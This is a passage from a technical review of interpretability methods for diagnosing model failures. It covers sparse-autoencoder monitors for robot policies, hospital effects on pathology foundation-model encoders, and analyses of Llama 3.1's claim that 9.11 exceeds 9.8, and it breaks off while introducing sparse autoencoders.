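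They also changed the colours of the image, and the policy did not fail once in 100 attempts, compared with 43 failures in 100 with normal colours. Because the policy did so much better with the changed colours, I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it as an example of a visible change that does no harm.

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the policy uses it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called MIND, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations and names its latents from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name must be correct at least 90 percent of the time that the latent is active, and must pass the same test on new attempts.

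Holding a latent at a high value while the robot was moving made the OpenVLA arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion latents. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. In another policy, π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. A latent's name can therefore correctly describe when it is active but incorrectly describe the effect of increasing it.

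MIND monitors how often each named latent is active and compares this with its average in successful attempts. The failure score is a weighted sum, so it divides exactly into contributions from each latent:

score − average score = Σ wⱼ (zⱼ − average zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one measure of a latent's recent activity, and wⱼ is its weight. Because the baseline is a typical success, a latent that should be active but isn't can contribute to the score. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. Someone watching the robot could not tell this from a misjudgement of the bowl's position.

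| π0.5 in simulation | Named latents | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures detected | 99% | 95% |
| False alarms on successful attempts | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

MIND explains failures much less well than it detects them. A language model turns MIND's output into a short note, and the failure type in the note was correct in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule applied to the same information did about as well, so the language model is not the main problem. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to a concept list that covers too few stages of each task. On a physical robot, the main version of the monitor was not clearly better than guessing, but the operator stopped the arm after about two seconds, so the recordings contained very little of each failure.

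The evidence also doesn't establish why the robot failed. The contributions explain only why the monitor's score was high. Holding a latent at a high value shows that it can influence the arm, but not that it caused a particular mistake. A direct test would be to replay a failed attempt, suppress "gripper closing next" until the gripper reaches the bowl, and see whether the robot succeeds.

Some recent methods do not use the policy's activations. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks relationships between objects, partly because a policy's internal features may not be available. *Foresight* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see next. Like the β-VAE, this network is separate from the policy, but its predictions depend on the actions the policy is about to take. It can therefore give different warnings for two policies facing the same scene, which the β-VAE cannot do.

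## Tissue slides from different hospitals

The rain detector in the driving experiments had its own encoder, so its latents could not show what the steering network responded to. In pathology, by contrast, the classifier makes its diagnosis only from the vectors a large encoder produces, so any effect of a particular hospital's slides must come through those vectors. Researchers can identify the hospital from the vectors of every such encoder they have tested. Whether this hospital information leads to wrong diagnoses depends heavily on how the classifier was trained.

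### From slide to diagnosis

A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, and scans it. The scan can have billions of pixels, so software divides it into small square tiles. A pathology foundation model is a large encoder, trained on unlabelled tiles, that turns each new tile into a vector. For example, Virchow2 was trained on 3.1 million slides and produces 2,560 numbers per tile. To detect a particular cancer, researchers usually freeze the encoder, so its weights don't change, and train a small classifier on the vectors from labelled tiles. This needs far fewer labels than training a whole network. To diagnose a whole slide, they add an aggregator, which combines the vectors of all the slide's tiles into a single vector.

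Laboratories preserve, cut and stain tissue differently, and they use different scanners. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) note in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that in Camelyon, a widely used collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, the tiles from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another. A slide from a new hospital can be OOD for the classifier even if the encoder has learned from many slides like it, because the classifier's labelled training slides may come from only one or two hospitals.

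### Neighbours from the same hospital

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten encoders. They collected 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres, with 100 tiles for each of the 20 combinations available. For every tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar encodings and counted two things, which they added up over all tiles:

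robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. An encoder that produced random vectors would score about 1, because cancer types and centres are spread over these tiles in the same proportions.

The index measures which property affects distance more, so an encoding with a high score can still reveal the centre. De Jong and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify the centre from the encoding, and it was right 93 to 99 percent of the time. With a shortened version of Virchow2's encoding, it was 95.7 percent accurate for the centre and 78.6 percent for the cancer type.

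De Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among its neighbours, to test whether the centre contributed to errors. When this classifier is wrong, the neighbours that led to the wrong label can be identified. The researchers looked at breast and colon cancer, the two types with tiles from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 it was above 95 percent among the closest neighbours.

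This explains the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has to include every latent when it measures distance. A linear classifier could give no weight to the latents that track the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that the tiles on which neighbours from the same centre misled the nearest-neighbour classifier were also harder for logistic regression. This suggests that those latents may affect linear classifiers too, but some tiles contain too little recognizable tissue to identify the cancer type. Such a tile would be hard for any classifier, and its nearest neighbours might share its stain because there is little else to match.

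### Two indices with the same name

PathoROB is a public benchmark from a larger group that includes de Jong and Teuwen. It covers 28 classes of tissue from 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop it. Its developers tested 20 encoders and could identify the hospital from the encodings with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

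It would be easy to conclude that every encoder did worse than Virchow2's earlier 1.2, but PathoROB uses a different formula:

PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class from a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class from the same centre. The index ignores neighbours that match on both class and centre or on neither, and excludes tiles from the same slide altogether. It ranges from 0 to 1, whereas the 2025 ratio has no upper limit.

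The difference is easy to see with ten neighbours of one lung cancer tile. The three neighbourhoods below are invented:

| | Same cancer, same centre | Same cancer, other centre | Other cancer, same centre | Neither | 2025 ratio | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8/6 = 1.33 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0/2 = 0 |

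The two scores correspond only when SO and OS are equal, which makes the ratio 1 and the PathoROB index 0.5. Other scores can't be converted, and the order can even change from one formula to the other, as it does for A and C. Neighbours that match in both cancer and centre pull the 2025 ratio towards 1, which hides that C has no neighbour with the same cancer from another centre.

### Why a classifier may ignore the hospital

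An encoding can contain information about which hospital a slide came from without the classifier using it. Suppose, in another invented example, that an encoding has two latents. The first is +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. The second tracks the stain and is +2 for hospital A and −2 for hospital B. The classifier is a linear SVM, which maximizes the margin between the two classes. A positive score means tumour.

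If both hospitals supply both kinds of tissue, the stain is no help, and training gives

score = 1 × tumour + 0 × stain

If all the tumours come from A and all the normal tissue comes from B, both latents separate the groups perfectly. The widest margin now uses both, and the stain gets twice the weight because it varies twice as much:

score = 0.2 × tumour + 0.4 × stain

| New tile | Tumour latent | Stain latent | Score after balanced training | Score after one-sided training |
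|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | +1 | +2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Tumour, hospital B | +1 | −2 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Normal, hospital A | −1 | +2 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Normal, hospital B | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The encodings are the same in both cases and identify the hospital without error, but only the second classifier misses the tumour from hospital B.

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues ran much the same experiment on real tissue in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024). They trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from normal tissue, using 30,000 Camelyon tiles from two hospitals. With balanced training data, the classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate. When every training tumour came from one hospital and every normal tile from the other, and the test tiles had the opposite arrangement, accuracy fell below 50 percent, which is worse than guessing.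 Accuracy already dropped significantly when five sixths of the tumours came from one hospital and five sixths of the normal tiles from the other.

I find this the most convincing evidence that the hospital can cause wrong diagnoses, because only the mixture of training tiles changed, while the encoders and the type of classifier stayed the same. It is equally good evidence that this doesn't have to happen, since the balanced classifiers got more than 90 percent of the test tiles right even though a linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from these encodings.

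Kömen and colleagues also adjusted the colours of all tiles to a common standard before encoding them. This helped when the training data were unbalanced, but in the most extreme case the classifiers were still worse than guessing. Linear classifiers could still identify the hospital from the adjusted tiles, with over 97 percent accuracy for most encoders, so tiles from different hospitals differ in more than overall colour.

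Comparisons between encoders also show that how much an encoder reveals about a slide's origin is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the same study, newer encoders such as UNI generally revealed the hospital more clearly than older ones, but their accuracy held up slightly better as the training data became more one-sided. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven encoders on prostate tissue. HistoEncoder was the most revealing about which slide a tile came from, with 90.3 percent accuracy, and gave the best results on slides left out of training, at 59.7 percent. The figures for Virchow2 were 81.0 and 47.2 percent. The test used only nine slides, all from one hospital, so the ranking might well change with more data.

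Finding out whether a classifier uses a piece of information requires testing the classifier itself. *DDxBasis* (2026) does this for classifiers built on a frozen encoder for medical images, including chest X-rays. It compares how well the classifier ranks patients when a cue points to the right diagnosis with how well it ranks them when the cue points to the wrong one. On the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, the angle from which the X-ray was taken made a difference of 0.225. Rotation of the film made a difference of only 0.046, just below the preset limit of 0.05. Filling in the black corners that rotation leaves in the image barely changed this difference, which became 0.051, so it had to come from something else in those films.

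### Whole slides

A diagnosis draws on many tiles, and an aggregator that combines thousands of them could in principle dilute the influence of the hospital. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six encoders, two aggregators and four sets of slides, each from two hospitals. They varied the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the hospital determines the diagnosis. Kömen and colleagues' five-sixths mixture corresponds to a V of 0.67. They kept the number of training slides constant and used test slides in which hospital and diagnosis were not associated.

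Accuracy fell as V rose, so the aggregators did not remove the problem. CONCH and KEEP, two encoders trained on images together with text, still performed well at high V on breast cancer slides from a public American collection, but most other combinations became much less accurate.

Carretero and colleagues summarize each combination by its average accuracy across all values of V. For CONCH on the lymph node slides, this was 79.1 percent with one aggregator and 66.2 percent with the other. The encoder was the same, so the aggregator clearly affects accuracy. But the average reflects both general accuracy and resistance to the hospital's influence, and one aggregator may just be better at finding small tumours.

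They also tried to remove hospital differences from the encodings with ComBat, a statistical correction borrowed from genetics. ComBat estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the latents, then reverses this while trying to preserve biological differences. Average accuracy fell in 34 of 48 combinations. De Jong and colleagues had expected such difficulties. Hospitals treat different patients, so the directions in latent space that track the hospital probably overlap with those that track disease, and removing the hospital information damages the disease information too.

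In all these experiments, the researchers created the association on purpose. It is much harder to say how often it misleads classifiers in practice. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm an independent external test in only 173 (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026).

### CRoMa, a margin for each tile

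The PathoROB index gives each encoder a single score, but it may leave out many tiles. It includes a tile only if the tile's neighbours include at least one of the same class from another hospital or one of another class from the same hospital. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10 to 46 percent of Camelyon tiles counted, depending on the encoder, so the index compares encoders on different sets of tiles.

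Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches outwards from each tile until it has found five neighbours of each type, however far away they are:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance from a tile to the five nearest tiles with the same biology from another hospital, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with different biology from the same hospital. If these are 0.20 and 0.30, the margin is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. A negative margin means that the hospital influences that tile's encoding more than the biology does.

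| Encoder | Median margin on Camelyon | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but the hospital dominates for many more tiles in CONCH. An index for the whole encoder would not show this difference.

Grisi and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly associated, and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy the classifiers lost. Classifiers lost less when their encoder had a higher median margin. Across 20 encoders, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals in the training data, depending on the dataset, and 0.64 to 0.85 on new hospitals. The PathoROB index predicted the losses on the training hospitals about as well, so CRoMa's main advantage is that it gives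 a value for every tile.

CRoMa's median also had a rank correlation of −0.94 with how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the hospital. This is consistent with the finding that information about the hospital is often harmless, because a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies the hospital well only when the hospital has a large effect on distance, whereas a linear classifier can detect even a small effect. In the invented example, the stain got more weight than the tumour because it varied more. A large hospital effect is dangerous in the same way, but only if the hospital is correlated with the label in the training data. CRoMa therefore predicts which encoders are risky to combine with one-sided training data, but it can't show whether an existing classifier has made a particular mistake because of the hospital.

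A negative margin could still help pick out tiles for closer inspection. Grisi and colleagues suggest looking for types of tissue or groups of patients that are common among those tiles, although they have not yet shown that this works. The method also requires a label for the suspected cause, so it can compare hospitals but can't reveal that the real problem was, say, a scanner that two of them share.

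### Fine-tuning the encoder

Another approach is to retrain the encoder so that the hospital has less effect on the encoding. This requires images of the same tissue with different stains and scanners, which the PLISM dataset provides. It contains adjacent slices of tissue from 46 organs, stained in 13 ways and each scanned on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of every location. These versions are also close to the ideal baseline for an attribution when explaining a failure.

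*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, a method that trains on these versions. The encoder receives a tile with one combination of stain and scanner and must find the same location among 900 tiles with another combination. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the encoder can identify the right one only by its tissue. The method adds new weights, less than 5 percent of the encoder's total, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

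SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. These gains are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each encoder to keep. The encoders also became better at finding the matching tile in a separate test without this problem, which used scanners and stains held back from training. However, the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on PathoROB's own classification task changed by no more than half a percentage point.

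*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for ten encoders but doesn't describe the training method. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's encodings of Camelyon tiles clustered by hospital, not by whether the tiles contained tumour. Afterwards, they clustered by tumour versus normal tissue, with the hospitals mixed together. None of these hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

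Filiot and colleagues also report a 43 percent improvement on other benchmarks, measured as the average improvement in the encoders' combined ranks. The scores changed much less. On 63 whole-slide tasks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. These gains are small but fairly consistent, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed much useful information along with the stain.

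The index may have risen much more than accuracy because most classifiers in these benchmarks were not relying on the hospital in the first place. Fine-tuning should help more when the training data are one-sided. One could measure this benefit by repeating Kömen and colleagues' experiment with the original and fine-tuned encoders and comparing how far accuracy falls. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well a classifier copes with such a shift.

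Changing the classifier's training data may also be enough. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed fairly well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

The same kind of controlled change can test an explanation for a single error. If a classifier misses a tumour in a slide from a new hospital, the laboratory can rescan the slide on a scanner used for the classifier's training images, or stain an adjacent slice by the method used for those images. If the diagnosis becomes correct with the new scan, the scanner contributed to the error, because the tissue and the stain are the same. An adjacent slice contains slightly different cells, so a changed diagnosis there is weaker evidence, and ruling out chance would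 take several slices. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, instead simulate the change of stain by adjusting the image towards measured staining conditions. This keeps every cell in place and links a change in the diagnosis to a specific property of the stain.

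## A language model that says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In 2024, several chatbots gave the wrong answer when people asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta. Anyone can download it and inspect its activations, so several teams used it to look for the cause of the error.

Newer models generally get this question right. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on comparing decimals and measured how long the numbers could get before accuracy fell below 90 percent. Claude handled much longer decimals than the other two. Even these models now have successors, so the Llama case is interesting mainly for the methods used to explain it.

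It is hard to say whether the question is OOD for Llama, because Meta has not published the training data and decimals are common in ordinary text. The question is unusual in a narrower sense, because "9.8" and "9.11" could also be dates or Bible verses. Many of the neurons that respond to dates and verses are active for this question. Llama therefore encodes the two numbers close to dates and verses, which are ordered differently from decimals, since September 11 comes after September 8.

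### From activation to attribution

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which contains the neurons and processes each token separately. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

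Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, too many to interpret by hand. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an independent research lab, fine-tuned a second language model to describe every neuron and published the descriptions (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). On automated metrics, these were about as good as a human expert's.

The same lab's Monitor, which Meng, Huang and colleagues released in October 2024, uses these descriptions to show which neurons are involved in an answer. It can rank neurons by activation or by attribution. For the decimal question, ranking by activation turned up neurons for the September 11 attacks and for gravity, which accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second squared. Ranking by attribution also turned up neurons for Bible verses.

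Gravity may explain why 9.8 is a familiar number, but not why it would seem smaller than 9.11. Verse numbering could, because verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 8. But a plausible explanation is not enough, because neurons for climbing were also active and turned out not to matter, even though American rock-climbing grades run 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, which is also the wrong order for decimals.

### Switching off the verse neurons

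Meng and colleagues then switched off the neurons they suspected, a step missing from the study of coral drawings. They tested Llama on 1,280 comparisons.

| Neurons switched off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| 500 neurons for Bible verses | 76% |
| Combined groups | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

The verse neurons clearly affect the answer. Without them, the error rate fell from 45 to 24 percent, a drop of a little under half. The other groups added at most three percentage points to that drop, whichever of the two figures is correct.

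Meng and colleagues also suggest that suppressing any distracting activity might help, whatever it is about. Switching off random neurons does little to rule this out because it barely changes the model's activity. Five hundred neurons are about 0.1 percent of the total, and most of a random selection will be nearly inactive on any given question. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that language models depend on relatively few strong activations. In one of their experiments, which testingthewaters (2026) summarizes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

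A fairer control would be 500 neurons that are as active as the verse neurons and have equally high attributions, but whose descriptions are unrelated to verses or dates. The climbing neurons provide a little evidence of this kind. They were active but harmless, so at least some irrelevant activity does not interfere with the model's answer.

A reader who commented on Transluce's introductory letter described a similar repair. Llama answered that there are no r's in "berry". Monitor showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When those neurons were suppressed, Llama correctly answered two. This result comes from a single question and fits both explanations, since the rupee neurons may have supplied a wrong meaning for "rs", or Llama may simply do better with fewer active neurons.

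### What a neuron's description leaves out

Meng and colleagues chose the 500 neurons by their descriptions, so the result is only as specific as those descriptions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the same Llama model adds the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, of the kind Monitor uses, does not mention John.

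As with the robot arm's motion latents, a description of when a neuron is active may not describe its effect. A neuron described as "Bible verses" might add something about religion, or something like "treat the number after the separator as a whole number". Only the second effect would explain the error, and a neuron with that effect might be just as active for software version numbers. The ablation shows that these neurons contribute to the error, but it doesn't show that the error has anything to do with the Bible.

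Researchers have long doubted whether single neurons can be labeled accurately, because many respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to encode unrelated concepts. If that is right, switching off the "verse" neurons also removes whatever else they encode. This problem was a major reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the concepts.

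In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring things. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

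On this view, a neuron that responds to verses, dates and version numbers may detect a single concept, namely numbers that people count in order on either side of a separator. The label "Bible verses" would then be too narrow, as "honeycomb" may have been for the neuron that also responded to doormats and mazes.

The 90 percent figure is rough. Cammarata says it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports his concern that partial explanations are possible but a complete one is hard to guarantee. The article compares two audits of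 an older model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of its neurons, whereas about 70 percent of a recent sample of 500 appeared to have one main meaning. Both the tools and the standard changed between the audits, so the increase can't be attributed to either alone.

For diagnosing failures, the exceptions matter more than the average, because an unusual input may activate a neuron through a rarer pattern that a description based on the neuron's strongest activations would miss. testingthewaters makes the related argument that how interpretable a model appears depends on the dataset used to examine it.

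Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the problem by examining what each neuron adds. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still be active in many different contexts, as the "John" neuron has two contexts but only one output. For the decimal question, reading the output vectors of the 500 verse neurons could show whether they add anything about order or size.

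*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) finds that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. The paper, co-written by two of Monitor's creators, also introduces a method that uses attribution to trace how neurons influence one another. For the decimal question, this method could show where the verse neurons get their input and which later neurons depend on them.

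### Tokens and digits

The most common explanation of the error involves tokenization, not verses. Llama 3's tokenizer has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "9.11" becomes "9", "." and "11", while "9.8" becomes "9", "." and "8". Ni argues that a model given these tokens may compare the last ones and conclude that 11 is larger than 8. Ni recommends Llama 3's consistent way of splitting numbers, but in this example it produces the same split that Ni blames for the error.

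Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked at what happens after tokenization. They studied Llama 3 8B, the version before 3.1, and trained probes to read whole numbers from its hidden vectors. A probe for one digit places the digit t on a circle:

position = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Each step from one digit to the next is a 36-degree turn, which puts 9 next to 0. Together, the probes recovered all of a number's digits 91 percent of the time, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for reading the whole value from a single circle succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

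To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would be right 0.1 percent of the time. The circles therefore influence the output, although the model probably has other ways of encoding numbers.

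The digits also help explain ordinary mistakes. When two whole numbers differed only in the hundreds digit, Llama chose the wrong one 8 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when they differed only in the units. If it compared overall values, a difference of several hundred should be much easier to detect than one of a few units.

If a model compares "11" and "8" starting with the tens digit, 11 is larger. After a decimal point, it would instead have to align the digits from the left and compare the first 1 in "11" with the 8. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions for later work, so extending their findings to decimals is plausible but unproven.

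Neither the tokens nor the digits can fully explain the error, because switching off the verse neurons corrects many of the answers without changing the tokens. Llama is evidently able to compare these numbers.

### The right comparison behind a wrong answer

A model may encode the correct comparison and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked language models which of two numbers in different notations was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 55 percent of the time. A linear probe on its hidden vector at the end of the question identified the larger number 95 percent of the time.

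The match with Monitor's 55 percent is a coincidence, because the tasks are different. Yuchi and colleagues report that models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, so their result is not about comparing two decimals such as 9.8 and 9.11. The prompts also differed slightly, since the model saw a worked example before answering but not when the researchers trained and tested the probes.

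Still, if something similar happens with decimals, the encoding would contain the right comparison. The verse neurons might interfere with Llama's use of it, or Llama might never have learned to turn it into an answer. As with the robot policy, a probe can't distinguish between these possibilities. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not change the hidden vectors while the model was answering.

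Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised Llama's accuracy from 55.1 to 96.4 percent. Adding a training term that rewarded a clearer encoding of the comparison gave 95.8 percent, so it didn't help Llama, although it raised the average across seven models by about three points. Llama's result would be expected if the model already encoded the information and only needed training to use it.

Two of the other models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, almost always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were. The wrong answer to "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" is also the second number, so any test of the decimal error should include both orders.

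### Prompt format and layer 10

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) traced the error to the format of the prompt. The instruction-following Llama 3.1 8B chose 9.11 when the question came in the usual chat format or between "Q:" and "A:", but chose 9.8 when it came as plain text followed by "Answer:". The numbers have the same tokens in each format, which is further evidence that tokenization alone does not cause the error. However, an appendix describes the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, so it is unclear which prompt produced which result.

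In layer 10, format tokens such as headers and markers accounted for 75.6 percent of the attention output in the failing prompts, compared with 59.4 percent in the working prompt. Sandoval tested whether the format was drawing attention away from the numbers by varying this share between 40 and 60 percent, a range that includes the working prompt's level. The error remained, so the difference in share was not the cause.

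Copying activations between prompts worked better. When Sandoval replaced the layer 10 attention output in the failing prompt with the one from the working prompt, Llama answered correctly. The reverse swap produced the error, and the same procedure in neighbouring layers did not fix the error. This suggests that layer 10 matters, but it explains little about what went wrong there, because the inserted vectors come from a run that ends in the right answer and may contain whatever leads to it.

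Copying a whole layer instead of its attention output produced gibberish. Sandoval concludes that the formats have incompatible encodings. A simpler explanation may be that the procedure matches tokens by their position in the prompt, and prompts in different formats have different words at the same position.

The claim in the title is harder to accept. Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, and Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered heads repair the error, while seven do not and odd-numbered heads never do. The numbering of heads is largely arbitrary, because reordering them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. One figure also shows single even-numbered heads repairing the error, which contradicts the threshold of eight. The result needs to be replicated before other work relies on it.

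Sandoval ran the main tests 1,000 times, but at a setting where the model always picks its most probable next token. Repeating the same prompt then gives essentially the same answer every time, so the 1,000 runs amount to little more than one observation. The number of different questions matters much more, and there were only five pairs:

| Pair | Answer with "Q:" and "A:" | Repair |
|---|---|---|
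| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Failed |

The text reports that the repair worked on 80 percent of the pairs, but according to the table, the error occurred in two of the five pairs and the repair worked in one.

The three correct answers are also a problem for the other explanations. In all five pairs, the wrong number is larger if the digits after the point are read as a whole number, as in Bible verse numbers, so Llama should have failed on every pair if it always compared decimals that way. Associations with gravity and September 11 would not explain the failure on 10.9 and 10.11, even if they make 9.8 and 9.11 special. Monitor's much larger test also shows that the error is not confined to a few pairs.

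Sandoval also tried to correct the answer by steering eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 towards their values in the working prompt. These neurons were chosen because they seemed more active in the failing prompt, but steering them never fixed the answer. Sandoval infers that the neurons behind the error are also needed for the correct comparison. However, most of the eight had nearly the same activation in both prompts, so steering barely changed them. The result is weak evidence about Monitor's repair, which switched off 500 neurons that Meng and colleagues had chosen in a different way.

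### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Llama might encode "11" as two digits of a whole number, the verse neurons might make the model more likely to compare it that way, and the prompt format might affect how active those neurons are. Switching off the neurons, replacing the output of layer 10 and rewording the prompt would then each correct the answer by interrupting the same process at a different point. As in the invented coral example, a successful repair does not identify a single cause.

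One could test whether the format affects the answer through the verse neurons by recording their activity on both prompts, and again after replacing the attention output of layer 10. If the replacement corrects the answer but the verse neurons in later layers stay just as active, the format must affect the answer in some other way.

A probe trained on decimals, like the ones for mixed notation, would help locate the interference. If the probe gives the correct comparison whether or not the verse neurons are on, those neurons affect how Llama uses the comparison. If the probe is correct only when the neurons are off, they disrupt the comparison itself.

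Testing other pairs of numbers can show whether switching off the verse neurons helps by removing associations with Bible verses or by reducing distraction in general. The pair 9.2 and 9.8 has the same order as verses and as decimals, so if verse associations cause the error, switching off the neurons should not help and might hurt. If the benefit comes from reducing distraction, it should appear with such pairs too, provided Llama makes enough errors on them to leave room for improvement. The pair 9.8 and 9.411 can test whether the error occurs without verses or dates, since no chapter of the Bible has more than 176 verses and no month has 411 days. If Llama still chooses 9.411, and does so as often with the verse neurons off, it is probably just comparing 411 with 8 as whole numbers.

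## Misspelled prompts and the number of active latents

Switching off Llama's "Bible verse" neurons was only as informative as the descriptions of those neurons. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are supposed to be easier to interpret than neurons, but an input can be out-of-distribution (OOD) for the SAE as well as for the model.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) gave language models misspelled text and used SAEs to count the active latents. The count went up, and they concluded that typos make a model infer spurious concepts. However, the SAEs in their main experiment were also trained on data without typos, so the extra latents may reflect the SAE rather than the model.

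### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector x from the model, usually the residual stream for one token, and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

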